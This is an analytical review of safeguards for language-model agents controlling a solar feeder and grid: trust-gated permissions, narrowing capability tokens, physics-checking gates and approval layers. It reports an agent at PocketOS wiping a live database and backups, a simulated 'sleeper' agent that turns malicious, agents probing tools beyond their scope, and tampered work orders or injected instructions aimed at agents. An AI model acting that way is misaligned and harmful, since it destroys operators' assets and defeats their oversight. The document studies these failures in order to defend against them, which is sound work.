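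The paper gives reasonable support for the vulnerability half of the paradox, since the average rose with trust for all four models, but much less for the benefit half. The success rate it gives for Llama at high trust, 0.71, is identical to Llama's over-disclosure rate, and it cites the same chart for both. Success and over-disclosure are also hard to tell apart in some scenes. In one, a manager whose warehouse is on fire needs an employee's help to move the gold, and the employee can't get in without the password.

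The experiment is less relevant to trust scores than its title suggests. The agents had no tools, so it measured what they disclosed, not what they did. More importantly, the researchers declared the trust, so no agent had to earn it. The practical warning is that if the feeder agent's instructions label the fleet agent a trusted partner, the feeder agent may well check its requests less carefully, whatever the fleet agent's record.

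### Scores that open and close permissions

In *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026) claim to resolve the paradox by making an agent's authority depend on qualities that a controller keeps testing, so that agreeable behaviour alone is not enough. They score each agent on five layers: the reliability of its claims, its behaviour, its adherence to its role, its accountability to other agents, and its compliance with the institution's rules.

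Each layer has two running totals, *a* for passed checks and *b* for failed ones, and the score is *a* / (*a* + *b*). In their simulation, both totals shrink by 1.5% at every step, so that old evidence fades. A pass then adds 1 to *a*, and a failure adds 3 to *b*. An agent that passes 90% of its checks settles at

0.9 / (0.9 + 3 × 0.1) = 0.75,

which is deliberately lower than its real reliability. At that point *a* is about 60 and *b* about 20. One more pass raises the score to 0.753 and one failure lowers it to 0.722, so the agent needs about nine passes to make up for a single failure.

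Next, a low score on one layer lowers the scores of the layers that depend on it. Suppose an agent scores 0.9 for behaviour and 0.3 for the reliability of its claims, and the designer has set the strength of the link between them at 0.8. The behaviour score then falls to 0.9 × (1 − 0.8 × (1 − 0.3)) ≈ 0.40. The reasoning is that good behaviour means little if the agent's claims are unreliable.

The controller combines the adjusted scores with a generalised mean:

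combined score = (*w*₁*T*₁^*p* + *w*₂*T*₂^*p* + …)^(1/*p*).

Each *T* is a layer's adjusted score, and the weights *w* add up to 1. The weights shift towards whichever layer has caused the most harm recently. The exponent *p* determines how far good scores can make up for a bad one. For three equally weighted adjusted scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, *p* = 1 gives the ordinary mean, (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3) / 3 = 0.70, and *p* = −1 gives the harmonic mean, 3 / (1/0.9 + 1/0.9 + 1/0.3) = 0.54. As *p* goes towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score, 0.30, which is the weakest-link limit. The simulation used *p* = −6 and withdrew a high-risk permission when the combined score fell below 0.55.

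| Rule | Combined score | Permission at a threshold of 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean (*p* = 1) | 0.70 | Agent keeps it |
| Harmonic mean (*p* = −1) | 0.54 | Agent just loses it |
| Simulated setting (*p* = −6) | 0.36 | Agent loses it |
| Weakest-link limit | 0.30 | Agent loses it |

On the solar feeder, the ordinary mean would let a cooperative fleet agent that stays in its role keep changing export limits while most of its readings fail their checks. The weakest-link rule would stop it, but would also take authority away from a sound agent if a single check were faulty. In a storm, when communications drop out and many checks fail at once, every agent on the feeder could lose its authority within minutes. The harmonic mean is a compromise, and in this example the outcome depends on a margin of 0.01. An operator choosing *p* is trading one of these errors against the other, and the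 right choice depends on whether the plant is safer with a doubtful agent in control or with none.

Each permission has its own threshold for the combined score and can also require minimum scores on particular layers. The controller recalculates everything at each step and withdraws a permission as soon as the agent no longer qualifies for it. A fleet agent could therefore lose the right to change export limits but keep the right to read measurements, which suits a plant much better than removing the agent from the team.

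Nipu and colleagues prove that if a layer that all the others depend on falls low enough, the agent loses its high-risk permissions however well it behaves. They illustrate this with a simulated "sleeper", a compromised agent that acts well until step 80. After that, it passes only 30% of the checks on its claims but 93% of those on its behaviour. Over 400 runs, it lost the high-risk permission an average of 3.1 steps after the change. A gate based only on behaviour would have left the permission in place.

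The simulation used only random passes and failures at rates the researchers had chosen, with no language model or plant. An agent that lost its permission after about three steps must have been fairly close to the threshold already, because one failed check lowers a settled score by only a few hundredths. An honest agent might also lose its permission after a short run of bad luck, and the paper doesn't report how often that happens. The proof assumes that every layer has an informative check. For the fleet agent's claims about voltage, that would mean a measurement from another source.

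### Trust earned on small tasks

The main objection to all such scores is that an agent can earn trust on small tasks and then fail on a large one. An attacker could do this deliberately, behaving well for months to gain control of the whole feeder. An honest agent can also fail this way. A fleet agent may have made 500 small changes on mild days without a mistake but never have faced a storm with half its readings missing. The operator can learn little from this record about how the agent will handle such a storm.

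Nipu and colleagues answer with higher thresholds for riskier permissions and with checks that continue however well the agent behaves. This works if the agent begins to fail checks before it does any damage. Their sleeper agent failed 70% of the checks on its claims as soon as it began to misbehave, which gave the controller plenty of warning. An agent that stayed accurate until a single harmful order would keep its score until after the harm. The formula also ignores the size of a mistake. A failure adds 3 to *b* whether it concerned 4 kilowatts or 8 megawatts.

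The message filter works differently, evaluating each message separately, regardless of the sender's record. That should help against an agent that sends obviously suspect messages once it turns malicious. But He and colleagues discuss agents that first build up trust without testing any. Their filter is also weakest on plausible false facts, which are what a patient attacker would send.

Designers could keep a separate score for each kind of task and make large failures count for more. The agent could then no longer use its record on routine changes to gain control in a storm. But storms are rare, so the agent would have almost no record for them, and the operator would have to decide its authority there on some other basis.

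Trust scores are therefore more useful for taking authority away than for granting it. An agent that often fails on small changes should not make large ones, but even consistent success on small changes does not show that an agent can make large ones. On the feeder, a poor score would be a good reason to stop the fleet agent from changing export limits, but even a perfect score would not justify giving it control of all 26 solar systems when the task involves only four.

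## The case for permissions that shrink at every handover

If a fleet agent can reach only four solar plants, it cannot disturb the other 22, whatever its trust score. An engineer can list the commands that a credential allows, and ordinary software can block all the others, whereas nobody can inspect a language model and confirm that its judgement will hold up in an unfamiliar storm. The block works equally well whether the agent is malicious, deceived or wrong.

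Supporters of this view expect agents to make bad decisions sometimes and want to limit the damage in advance. For each agent on the feeder, they would ask how much harm it could do if all its decisions were bad.

### Least privilege and separate identities

Least privilege means giving each agent only the permissions its current task needs. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* describes an incident at PocketOS, which makes software for automotive businesses. In May 2026, an agent there encountered mismatched credentials during routine work and wiped the company's live database and backups. The chief executive said the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without asking a user to confirm them.

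An operator can set different limits for different agents only if the control software can tell them apart. If the planning, feeder and maintenance agents share one login, the fleet agent has to treat them all alike, and nobody can work out afterwards which one sent an order. Each agent therefore needs its own identity and a way to prove it. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) proposes tying each credential to one agent, so that a thief could not use a copied credential without that agent's private key. A separate secure module would hold the key and keep it out of the text the language model reads, so an attacker could not trick the model into revealing it.

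### Credentials that carry their own limits

Many computer systems use identity tokens, signed digital passes that identify the holder. *CAPMAS* (2026) explains that nobody can alter such a token once it is signed, so an agent that delegates with one has to hand over the whole token. A capability token specifies what its holder may do, and some designs let the holder add limits before passing it on. In an example from *CAPMAS*, an orchestrating agent restricts its broad token to one subject area for a manager agent, which then restricts it further to read-only access for a database agent.

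*CAPMAS* builds on macaroons, a type of token dating from 2014. They work as follows:

1. The service that issues the token uses a secret key to compute a code from the token's identifier.
2. To add a limit, the holder feeds the current code and the text of the limit into a one-way function. It then passes on the limit and the new code, but not the old code.
3. The next agent can add further limits in the same way. It can't remove one, because it cannot work backwards to the earlier code.
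4. The service, which knows the secret key, repeats the whole calculation and accepts the token only if the final codes match. It also checks that the command obeys every limit.

On the feeder, the planning agent's token might allow releases anywhere on the circuit until 15:00. The feeder agent would receive a version limited to one zone and 400 kilowatts, and the fleet agent would receive one limited to four named plants. The bug that made the fleet agent apply new limits to all 26 systems would then do far less harm, because the service would reject the other 22 commands.

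*AgentCap* (2026) describes how to check a whole chain of such tokens. The checking software starts from the last agent's token and works back to the first. At each handover it confirms that the signature is valid, that the new token is narrower than its parent, and that nobody has withdrawn it. A request to widen authority counts as malformed, so nobody can approve it. Separate rules set which types of agent may delegate to which and how many handovers a chain may have.

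The limits are useful only if the device or service that receives the command can interpret them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* sets the same condition for macaroons. An inverter that obeys any set-point from a logged-in account cannot apply a limit such as "four plants, 400 kilowatts, until 15:00". The utility would have to put a gateway in front of such inverters and block every other route to them.

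### The narrowing rule

The rule behind these designs is that a delegate's permissions must lie within both what the delegator holds and what the task needs:

permissions of delegate ⊆ permissions of delegator ∩ needs of task.

The first condition stops an agent from granting authority it doesn't have. The second stops it from passing on all of its authority, which is how the fleet agent came to control 26 systems for a job involving four plants.

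Tomašev and colleagues propose both conditions. They would limit the operations an agent may perform as well as the tools it may use, for example by giving it read-only access to certain rows of a database. They also suggest "meta-permissions", which govern what an agent may grant to others. An agent can be good at setting export limits and still be a poor judge of which other agents should have that power, so an outside verifier might have to approve the transfer.

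Tomašev and colleagues propose stricter permissions for critical infrastructure than for routine work. Agents doing reversible, low-stakes tasks could keep standing permissions. Agents would get access to control systems only when a task required it and only until the task ended, with approval from a person or third party where appropriate. Tomašev and colleagues ran no experiments, so the design still needs to be tested.

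Deciding which permissions a task needs is the difficult part. *CAPMAS* uses a trained language encoder to infer them from a written request. This is convenient, but the limits then depend on a model's interpretation of the request, which is the kind of dependence they were meant to avoid. For a feeder, fixed templates would be safer. An order to release power in a zone would always produce a credential for the plants in that zone, and engineers could test every template beforehand. However, agents could not handle a request without a template.

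### An algebra for combining permissions

*A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) defines narrowing as mathematical operations. It describes an agent's authority as a "policy state" with seven parts, including its tools, the data it may use and its budget. When one agent calls another, the software combines their states and keeps the stricter value for each part. The table applies five of the parts to the feeder, with invented values. The paper's budget covers running costs, but the same operation works for kilowatts.

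| Part of the policy state | Feeder agent | Fleet agent | Delegated call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security profile | High | Medium | High |
| Tools | Read voltages; set export limits | Set export limits; restart inverters | Set export limits |
| Budget | 400 kW | 1,000 kW | 400 kW |
| Human approval | Not required | Required | Required |
| Records to keep | Who gave the order | Output before and after | Both |

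Tripathi and colleagues prove that combining two states never adds authority or removes a duty to seek approval or keep records. They also prove that the result is the least restrictive state that satisfies both inputs. The second property matters because a system that refused every request would have the first.

The operation does not by itself ensure least privilege, because it considers the permissions the two agents hold but not what the task needs. If both agents may set limits for all 26 solar systems, the delegated call may too, even if the task needs fewer. A designer could fix this by writing the task's needs as a third policy state and combining it with the other two.

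The rule also limits a whole chain to the tools that every agent in it holds, so the planning agent would need permission to set inverter limits even though it never contacts an inverter. *Proof-of-Continuity* suggests recording what each agent may cause, which would avoid giving the planning agent a login it doesn't need. The same record would stop the confused deputy on the feeder, because the maintenance agent may not cause a change in export limits.

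Tripathi and colleagues tested their software on 1,936 events they designed, 842 of which broke a policy. The events took place in enterprise software, with documents, databases and published services. They compared the software they were testing with a conventional system that combined user roles with lists of allowed tools.

| Measure | Roles and lists | Policy algebra |
|---|---|---|
| Policy-breaking events stopped or held | 67.1% | 94.8% |
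| Legitimate events stopped or held | 2.1% | 4.2% |
| Delegations that weakened the security profile | 31 of 188 | 0 of 188 |
| Tasks completed | 90.7% | 86.9% |
| Median delay per check | 38 ms | 71 ms |

The 94.8% covers 798 events, of which the software refused 619 outright. It sent another 121 to a person for approval, so the final protection in those cases depended on that person's decision. In the other 58, it made the agent save usable work before its budget ran out. The doubling of wrongly stopped events would also matter more on a feeder than in an office, because blocking an order to cut exports while the voltage is too high prolongs the danger.

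The 44 events that got through arose mostly from wrong or missing descriptions, such as mislabelled documents and incomplete information about tools. Tripathi and colleagues set out the reason in an inequality:

P(unsafe action allowed) ≤ P(facts wrong) + P(unsafe action allowed, given correct facts).

Their proofs concern only the last term. If the software has the wrong facts in 2% of cases, even a flawless policy engine can't guarantee a failure rate below 2%.

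### Three delegates and one megawatt

Narrowing every grant is not enough when an agent has several delegates, because the grants can add up to more than the agent's own limit. Suppose the planning agent may raise exports by 1.0 megawatt in total and gives three delegates 0.5 megawatts each. A check that compares each grant only with the planning agent's limit would accept all three, even though together they allow 1.5 megawatts.

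The difference could decide whether the feeder stays within its limits. If the highest voltage starts at 1.015 and rises by 0.003 with every 0.1 megawatts, the authorised release would bring it to 1.045. Using all three grants in full would bring it to 1.060, above the limit of 1.05. This would happen even with every credential valid and every agent within its own limit.

Tripathi and colleagues therefore add a rule that the grants and whatever the parent keeps for itself must not exceed the parent's remaining budget:

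amount kept by parent + sum of amounts reserved for delegates ≤ parent's remaining budget.

The planning agent could satisfy this by giving each delegate a fixed third of a megawatt. The delegates would not have to communicate, but some capacity would go to waste. On a day when one zone could use 0.5 megawatts and cloud limited the other two to 0.1 each, the fixed shares would release about 0.53 megawatts, although 0.7 was available and within the budget.

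A shared budget avoids the waste by letting delegates draw on the same megawatt as they need it. The software that keeps the total must make reservations "atomic", finishing each one before starting the next. Otherwise, with 0.4 megawatts left, two delegates could each see enough for 0.3 and go ahead, bringing the total release to 1.2 megawatts. With atomic reservations, the second delegate would find only 0.1 left.

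However, every delegate must then reach the shared record before it acts. This gives up one of the main advantages of macaroons, which agents can narrow without contacting a central server. If the shared record failed, all three delegates could be stopped, and slow links to remote plants would delay each release. A reasonable compromise is to give each delegate a small fixed allowance for times when communications fail and keep the rest in the shared budget.

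The record must also include each use of a permission, since a delegate allowed to "raise exports by 0.5 megawatts" might do so three times. Setting a ceiling on a zone's total output would be safer, because repeating the same order would have no further effect.

Tripathi and colleagues prove that the budget rule works if reservations are atomic, but they leave it to future research to test the rule with delegates working at the same time. Tomašev and colleagues raise a wider problem, which is that permissions that are acceptable individually can be unsafe in combination. They suggest writing permission rules as code so that organisations can check the combined effect before deployment.

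### Eight months in a cloud network

*Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe et al., 2026) provides the best evidence from real operations, covering eight months of use at Microsoft. The "critical infrastructure" in the title is a cloud provider's computer network across hundreds of datacentres. A fault there could cut off millions of users, but the agents did not operate pumps, breakers or turbines.

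Every request from an agent passes through five layers of permission:

- **Platform:** membership of an approved security group.
- **Tool:** which services the agent may use.
- **Function:** which operations it may call, such as reading a device's details but not changing its settings.
- **Parameter:** which values it may enter, for example nothing that refers to a production system.
- **Context:** the circumstances, such as "only during an active incident" and "at most ten devices".

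Each request also identifies the agent and the person it acts for. The agent can do only what both are allowed to do, so it can never exceed that person's permissions.

More than 20 agents worked under these rules, carrying out about 450 operations a day. Malik and colleagues report no unauthorised changes, and the system blocked all 47 attempts it detected to gain extra privileges. It refused 0.3% of legitimate operations, and each check took 3.2 milliseconds on average. Agents regularly tried to use tools outside their scope because they hallucinated capabilities, which is a good reason to refuse anything the rules don't expressly allow.

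The rules forbid agents to change the core platform or network devices. When an agent flags a device for repair, it passes the job to a "playbook", a fixed sequence of steps that people have written, reviewed and tested. The zero therefore shows that the ban held, but it is little evidence of how safely an agent would use permission to make such changes itself. The researchers also did not compare the five layers with a simpler system, so each layer's contribution is unknown.

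The playbook arrangement may be the most useful part of the study for a utility. A feeder agent could decide that a release was worthwhile and ask a tested program to carry it out in small steps. But Malik and colleagues acknowledge that their rules apply to one agent at a time and do not fully cover cases where one agent's output becomes another's input. Their study is therefore good evidence for layered permissions but only weak evidence for permissions that pass down a chain.

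### Standards for agent identity

A utility and an outside aggregator can use narrowing credentials together only if their software interprets the credentials the same way. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* finds several proposals converging on permissions that narrow at each handover, but describes this as an intuition shared by a few early sources, not a settled consensus. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) lists the authorisation rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) among the emerging industry standards. MCP is a common way to connect AI models to tools, and its rules build on OAuth 2.1, a widely used framework for granting software access to an account. Tomašev and colleagues judged that MCP could not govern long delegation chains and that it gave callers full access to a tool, with no built-in way to make that access read-only.

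In the US, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on the problem through its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE). The centre began this work in February 2026 with a draft concept paper. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to adapt existing identity and access systems to agents, and drew more than 600 responses. In September, NIST (2026) completed general guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse, which are relevant to all kinds of stolen credentials.

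The latest step is Booth's (2026) post of 27 October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises the ten tenets. Every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. Organisations should keep what an agent may do separate from what it decides to try, involve people when the stakes rise, and keep records that the agent cannot alter.

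A supplier could not yet certify a product against these design principles. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. It plans demonstrations in enterprise and consumer settings, followed by a practice guide. According to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the centre is still taking comments on a rolling basis. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US agencies now use for AI.) Utilities that want credentials that narrow at each handover today will have to agree the details with each supplier and aggregator.

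### Permitted actions at the wrong moment

The main objection to relying on permissions is that an action can be authorised and still be dangerous in the plant's present state. Suppose that at noon the fleet agent receives a credential to raise exports from four plants by 400 kilowatts before 15:00. The highest voltage is 1.020 and the increase would add 0.015, so the credential looks safe. At 14:00 a factory on the feeder shuts down, local demand falls, and the highest voltage climbs to 1.040. If the fleet agent now uses its credential, the voltage will reach 1.055. Shrinking the credential would not have helped, because it already granted only what the task needed.

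Supporters can reply that permissions can depend on the state of the plant. The credential could allow the release only while the highest voltage is no more than 1.030, which would keep the result at or below 1.045. Existing designs already include similar conditions. Microsoft's context layer can restrict an agent to active incidents, and *Agent-ZTA* (2026) changes permissions along a chain in response to security events, so an alert about one agent can restrict requests further down the chain or trigger a review of operations further up. Neither design uses voltages or flows, but a gateway with access to those measurements could apply the same idea to them.

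For this to work, the gateway must check the voltage when the command arrives, because a reading from noon is a poor guide to the voltage at 14:00. The reading must also come from a source other than the fleet agent, because an agent that supplies the reading used to authorize its own command can in effect grant itself permission. Several agents can also pass the same check at once. If three fleet agents each see 1.030 and each plan to add 0.010, they would raise the voltage to 1.060, so the gateway has to consider their commands together.

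A single threshold is also crude, because the same 400 kilowatts raises the voltage more at the far end of the line than near the substation, and the effect changes when engineers switch part of the circuit to another supply. An operator could set the threshold for the worst case, but that would waste solar power on most days. Alternatively, the gateway could calculate how each command would affect the feeder in its current state, but it would need a model of the network as well as a list of permissions.

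## The case for a physics check outside the agents

A gateway that calculates the effect of each command could have stopped the 14:00 release on the solar feeder without knowing who ordered it. Supporters of a physics check would build the main defence around this calculation. If no dangerous command can reach the equipment, it matters much less what an agent intends, who authorised it or whether an intruder has fooled it.

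Engineers can also verify a physics check much more easily than a language model. Nobody can prove that a model will never give a bad order, and a new version would need testing all over again. The check can be a short program that compares predicted voltages with fixed limits, and it can stay the same when the model changes. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) makes this point about control systems in general, arguing that verifying the safety mechanism does not become harder as the main controller grows more complex.

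### Runtime assurance and the simplex architecture

Runtime assurance means checking a controller's outputs while the system is running and replacing them when they would be unsafe. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes an early version, the simplex architecture, which was developed to make factory upgrades safer. In one of the paper's anecdotes, researchers found a way to improve a product's yield and quality, but the line manager rejected it because the last attempt to change the control software had shut down the process. Running several copies of the software and taking a majority vote would not have helped, because the old copies outvote the upgraded ones until engineers upgrade a majority, at which point a bug in the upgrade can shut down the plant.

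The simplex architecture has three parts. An untrusted controller does the work, and may do it very well, but nobody has verified it. A simple, verified monitor watches the plant. When the plant gets too close to a limit, the monitor hands control to a safe controller, which may be less efficient but which engineers have shown can keep the plant within its limits. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the rule for one version:

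command sent = untrusted controller's command, if the predicted next state is in the safe set; otherwise the safe controller's command.

The untrusted controller can also be a person. Hobbs and colleagues describe an F-16 student pilot who lost consciousness in a steep turn in May 2016. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Without needing any information about why the pilot had stopped flying, an automatic system detected the coming collision, levelled the wings and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

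The "safe set" in the rule excludes states that are within the limits but from which a violation is unavoidable. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car going 100 miles per hour two feet from a wall has not hit it but can no longer stop in time. The monitor must therefore hand over control to the safe controller while it can still prevent the violation.

All this depends on the monitor having accurate information about the plant's state. Sha and colleagues explicitly assume that the plant's states are observable and controllable, and Xia points out that the approach cannot handle false readings by itself. The model used for prediction must also be close enough to reality. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), a simplex design kept a path-following robot safe in simulation, but tests on a physical robot revealed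 effects missing from the model, and the researchers had to add safety margins.

### How TwinGridShield checks a command

For language-model agents in power systems, the usual adaptation is a gate that tests each command before releasing it. Rafy (2026), in *TwinGridShield*, describes a prototype that works as follows:

1. **Proposal.** The agent chooses from a fixed list of commands: change a generator's output, open a line, cut some of the load at a bus, or do nothing. The gate rejects commands with missing fields or values out of range. The agent has no credentials for the equipment, so it cannot go around the gate.
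2. **Prediction.** A digital twin, which is a computer model of the network, starts from a snapshot of the grid's current state and calculates how power would flow after the command.
3. **Rule.** The gate checks that the network would stay connected, that no line or generator would exceed its limits, and that the command would not cut too much load, either in total or to critical customers.
4. **Release or refusal.** If the command passes every check, the gate sends it to the control system. Otherwise nothing happens to the equipment, and the gate lists the violated limits and refers the case to a human operator or a separately certified controller.

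In symbols, the gate releases command *a* in state *x* only if *a* is well formed and

*f*(*x*, *a*) ∈ *S*,

where *f* is the twin's prediction and *S* is the set of states that satisfy all the limits.

Rafy gives the example of a tampered work order that tells an agent to open a heavily loaded line. Suppose a town needs 120 megawatts and is supplied by two identical lines that can each carry 100. Each line normally carries 60, and opening one would overload the other with all 120. The gate would block the command even if the agent had accepted the work order as genuine.

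Rafy proves that no released command can take the grid outside *S* if every command passes through the gate, the equipment obeys only released commands, and the twin predicts the relevant quantities exactly. A utility can meet the first two conditions by designing its control network carefully, but no model of a real grid predicts those quantities exactly.

### Zero unsafe releases, and then 30%

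Rafy tested the gate in 1,000 trials with varying loads on a standard network of 14 buses, five generators and 20 lines or transformers. In the 500 trials that simulated an agent under attack, the agent proposed 421 unsafe commands. Rafy compared how many of these commands each of four policies would release.

| Policy | Unsafe commands released under attack |
|---|---|
| No check | 421 |
| Check of the command's format | 421 |
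| Filter for suspicious text | 210 |
| TwinGridShield | 0 |

The gate also blocked no safe commands, and its median decision time was 0.18 milliseconds. The format check stopped none of the dangerous commands because they were all correctly formatted. The text filter missed attacks that disguised their instructions or hid them in a retrieved procedure.

Rafy used a random generator in place of a language model agent and set it to choose an unsafe command 84% of the time under attack, so the 421 does not measure how easily a real agent can be fooled. More importantly, Rafy used the same network model to label the commands as safe or unsafe and to decide which to release. The zero shows, as Rafy acknowledges, that the software applies its own rule correctly, but it does not measure how often the rule would be wrong about a real grid.

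A second experiment addresses that question more directly. Rafy altered the simulated grid but left the gate's model unchanged, then measured the share of truly unsafe commands that the gate accepted.

| Difference between model and grid | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each load off by a random amount, up to the given size | 1.9% | 4.0% | 5.6% |
| Every line's true capacity lower by the given amount | 10.2% | 16.9% | 30.1% |

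Errors in line capacity did more damage than errors in the loads because they all went in the dangerous direction, while the load errors went in both directions and partly cancelled out. In the two-line example, suppose demand is 90 megawatts and each line can carry only 80, but the gate has 100 in its records. The gate would let the agent open one line because demand is below the recorded capacity, and the other line would be overloaded by 10 megawatts.

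The utility could protect itself by entering each line's capacity as 20% lower than its records show. That would remove the errors in the bottom row, but if the records were right, the utility would give up a fifth of each line's capacity and refuse some safe commands. Rafy regards this as a decision for the grid's operators. The experiment suggests that they should put at least as much effort into checking equipment ratings as into the gate's software.

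### A control room with enforced approval

A gate can also enforce a procedure, such as asking a person first. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, built an assistant for control-room staff around a digital twin of the Greek transmission network. The language model chooses which analysis to run, and a separate layer of software enforces four rules:

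- The model can use only the tools on an approved list.
- It must finish within a fixed number of steps.
- It cannot run an action with side effects until the operator approves it.
- Every result it reports must come from the underlying calculations, with the layer itself filling in the numbers.

When the model proposes a restricted action, the layer issues a single-use token tied to the user, session, tool and exact inputs. The token expires after five minutes by default. The operator approves the action through a separate dashboard control, so a chat message claiming that the shift manager has already agreed has no effect.

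The four rules held in all 590 runs with the main model, including runs with injected instructions and reused tokens. They also held in all 1,416 runs of a comparison of four models, while the models' task completion rates ranged from 90% to 94%. This is good evidence that a gate's protection need not depend on the quality of the model behind it. When Mylonas and colleagues removed the layer, the main model carried out all 45 actions that should have needed approval. The layer's checks took 12 to 16 milliseconds per request, compared with nearly two seconds for the language model.

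However, the restricted actions were only a simulated line outage and two forecasts, none of which switched real equipment. The test program also approved the proposals in place of a human operator, so the experiment could not show whether a busy person would reject a bad one. In three of 60 runs, the model submitted a proposal to simulate the loss of one line when the user had requested two, an error a real operator would have had to notice.

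The rule about numbers did not guarantee the right answer either. In 11 of 310 ordinary runs, the model chose the wrong data or settings, for example by retrieving a forecast of generation when the question was about demand. The figures were genuine and correctly labelled, but they did not answer the question. Mylonas and colleagues plan to test whether human operators catch such mistakes.

### Harms missing from the model

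TwinGridShield uses DC power flow, a simplified calculation that covers the flow of active power but not voltage levels. It could therefore release a command that pushed the voltage on the solar feeder to 1.059. A fuller calculation would fix this, but Rafy says the prototype also omits reactive power, dynamic stability and cascading failures. Each addition would make the gate more complete but harder to verify, which would weaken one of the main arguments for having it.

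Even an excellent electrical model would omit some hazards. If an agent closes a breaker while a repair crew is still working on the line, every flow and voltage could stay within limits. Utilities would need a separate rule for crews, and the gate would then depend on someone's report that the crew had left.

A physics check also does not test whether a safe command serves the operator's purpose, so it would miss authority laundering. An intruder trying to cost a company money could cut exports from its solar plants without violating any limit. The claim that authorisation matters less is therefore fairly convincing for equipment damage, but not for theft, favouritism or waste.

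*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) goes further and argues that no single layer of enforcement can make a language-model agent safe, partly because nobody can list all its possible failures in advance. Supporters of a gate can reply that they only need to list the plant's dangerous states, which are fewer and well known to engineers. The reply has merit, but the repair crew example shows how easily engineers can leave something off that list too.

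### Safe steps to an unsafe state

TwinGridShield tests one command at a time against one snapshot, so a series of acceptable commands can still leave the grid in a dangerous state. Suppose three identical lines supply a town that needs 120 megawatts, and each can carry 70. With all three in service, each carries 40, and the town could lose any one of them without an overload. An agent then asks to open one line. The other two would carry 60 each, so the gate allows it. If lightning then disables another line, the last one must carry all 120 megawatts and also fails.

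Grid operators use the N−1 criterion, which requires the network to keep working if any single component is lost. A gate that checks the physics of agents' commands could apply this criterion by repeating its calculation for each possible single loss, but this would take many more calculations per command.

Other sequences of orders take hours to cause trouble. Suppose a town's water tank must always hold at least 200 cubic metres, and evening demand will exceed the pumps' full output by 20 cubic metres an hour for four hours. To save electricity, an agent runs the pumps slowly all afternoon. Each order keeps the tank above 200, so a check on the current level would allow them all. At 18:00 the tank holds 230, and even at full power the pumps cannot stop it from falling to 150.

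This is the same problem as the car and the wall, but it develops more slowly. To prevent the shortage, the gate would have to require 280 cubic metres at 18:00. Setting that requirement would take a forecast of demand, so any errors in the forecast would carry over to the gate.

Commands from different agents can combine in the same way. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) describes a distributed form of simplex in which each agent runs its own local check. The safety of the whole system then depends on how those checks interact. On a single feeder, one gate could instead handle commands one at a time, as the shared budget does with reservations, and update its snapshot after each command.

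### Failures to act

A gate that only checks commands cannot prevent harm caused by an agent that fails to send one. Suppose the factory on the feeder shuts down and the voltage starts to climb, but the feeder agent is stuck waiting for a reply. The voltage passes 1.05 even though no unsafe command reaches the gate. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) notes that engineers routinely use watchdogs to detect software that has stopped making progress, but treats how to adapt them to language-model agents as an open question. A simple timer would catch an agent that had gone silent, but not one that kept wrongly reporting that no action was needed.

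Rafy's experiments counted unsafe commands released and safe commands blocked, but not necessary commands that were never sent, so they could not reveal this kind of failure. The release rule could also make an emergency worse. It requires the predicted state to satisfy every limit, so if a line is at 130% of its capacity, the gate would refuse a command that brought it down to 105%. The line would stay at 130% until a person or another controller stepped in. A better rule for emergencies would allow commands that reduce existing violations without creating new ones.

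The full simplex architecture handles inaction better, because its monitor watches the plant itself and its safe controller can act without a command. The unconscious F-16 pilot gave no dangerous command for a gate to block, and he was saved by a system that could fly the aircraft. TwinGridShield does nothing to the equipment after it refuses a command, which is safe only if the grid can run safely until help arrives. Some protective devices in existing plants act immediately, such as the circuit breaker that Sha and colleagues mention, which trips when the current is too high even if no controller has detected the problem.

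## The case for keeping language-model agents out of safety decisions

A circuit breaker can trip on high current without a language model. Several government cybersecurity agencies would leave such safety decisions to simple, tested devices and trained staff. Language-model agents could still prepare studies, summarise alarms and draft plans, but they would not decide whether a line is safe to energise or how high a voltage may go.

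CISA and its partners gave several reasons in their 2025 guidance for keeping language models out of safety decisions. A language model can hallucinate, producing a plausible but false reading or explanation. Developers usually build some randomness into its answers, so the same inputs can lead to different outputs. Auditors may be unable to trace why it gave a particular answer, and the agencies consider it an open question whether tools for explaining AI decisions are good enough for operational technology. AI systems may also fall short of the safety standards plants must meet. These reasons rest on the agencies' view of responsibility: "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety."

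These objections apply to language-model agents, not to automation in general. The agencies point out that plants already automate decisions with fixed control logic and with safety instrumented systems, which shut a process down when it passes a limit and are much easier to verify than a language model.

### Where the agencies would put AI

CISA and its partners list established and potential uses of AI at each level of the Purdue model, a hierarchy that runs from field devices to the head office.

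| Level | Uses of AI |
|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Supplying data to train models, mostly predictive ones, or to identify deviations |
| 1: local controllers | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or help maintain a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Models that look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Models that predict maintenance needs or make recommendations to operators |
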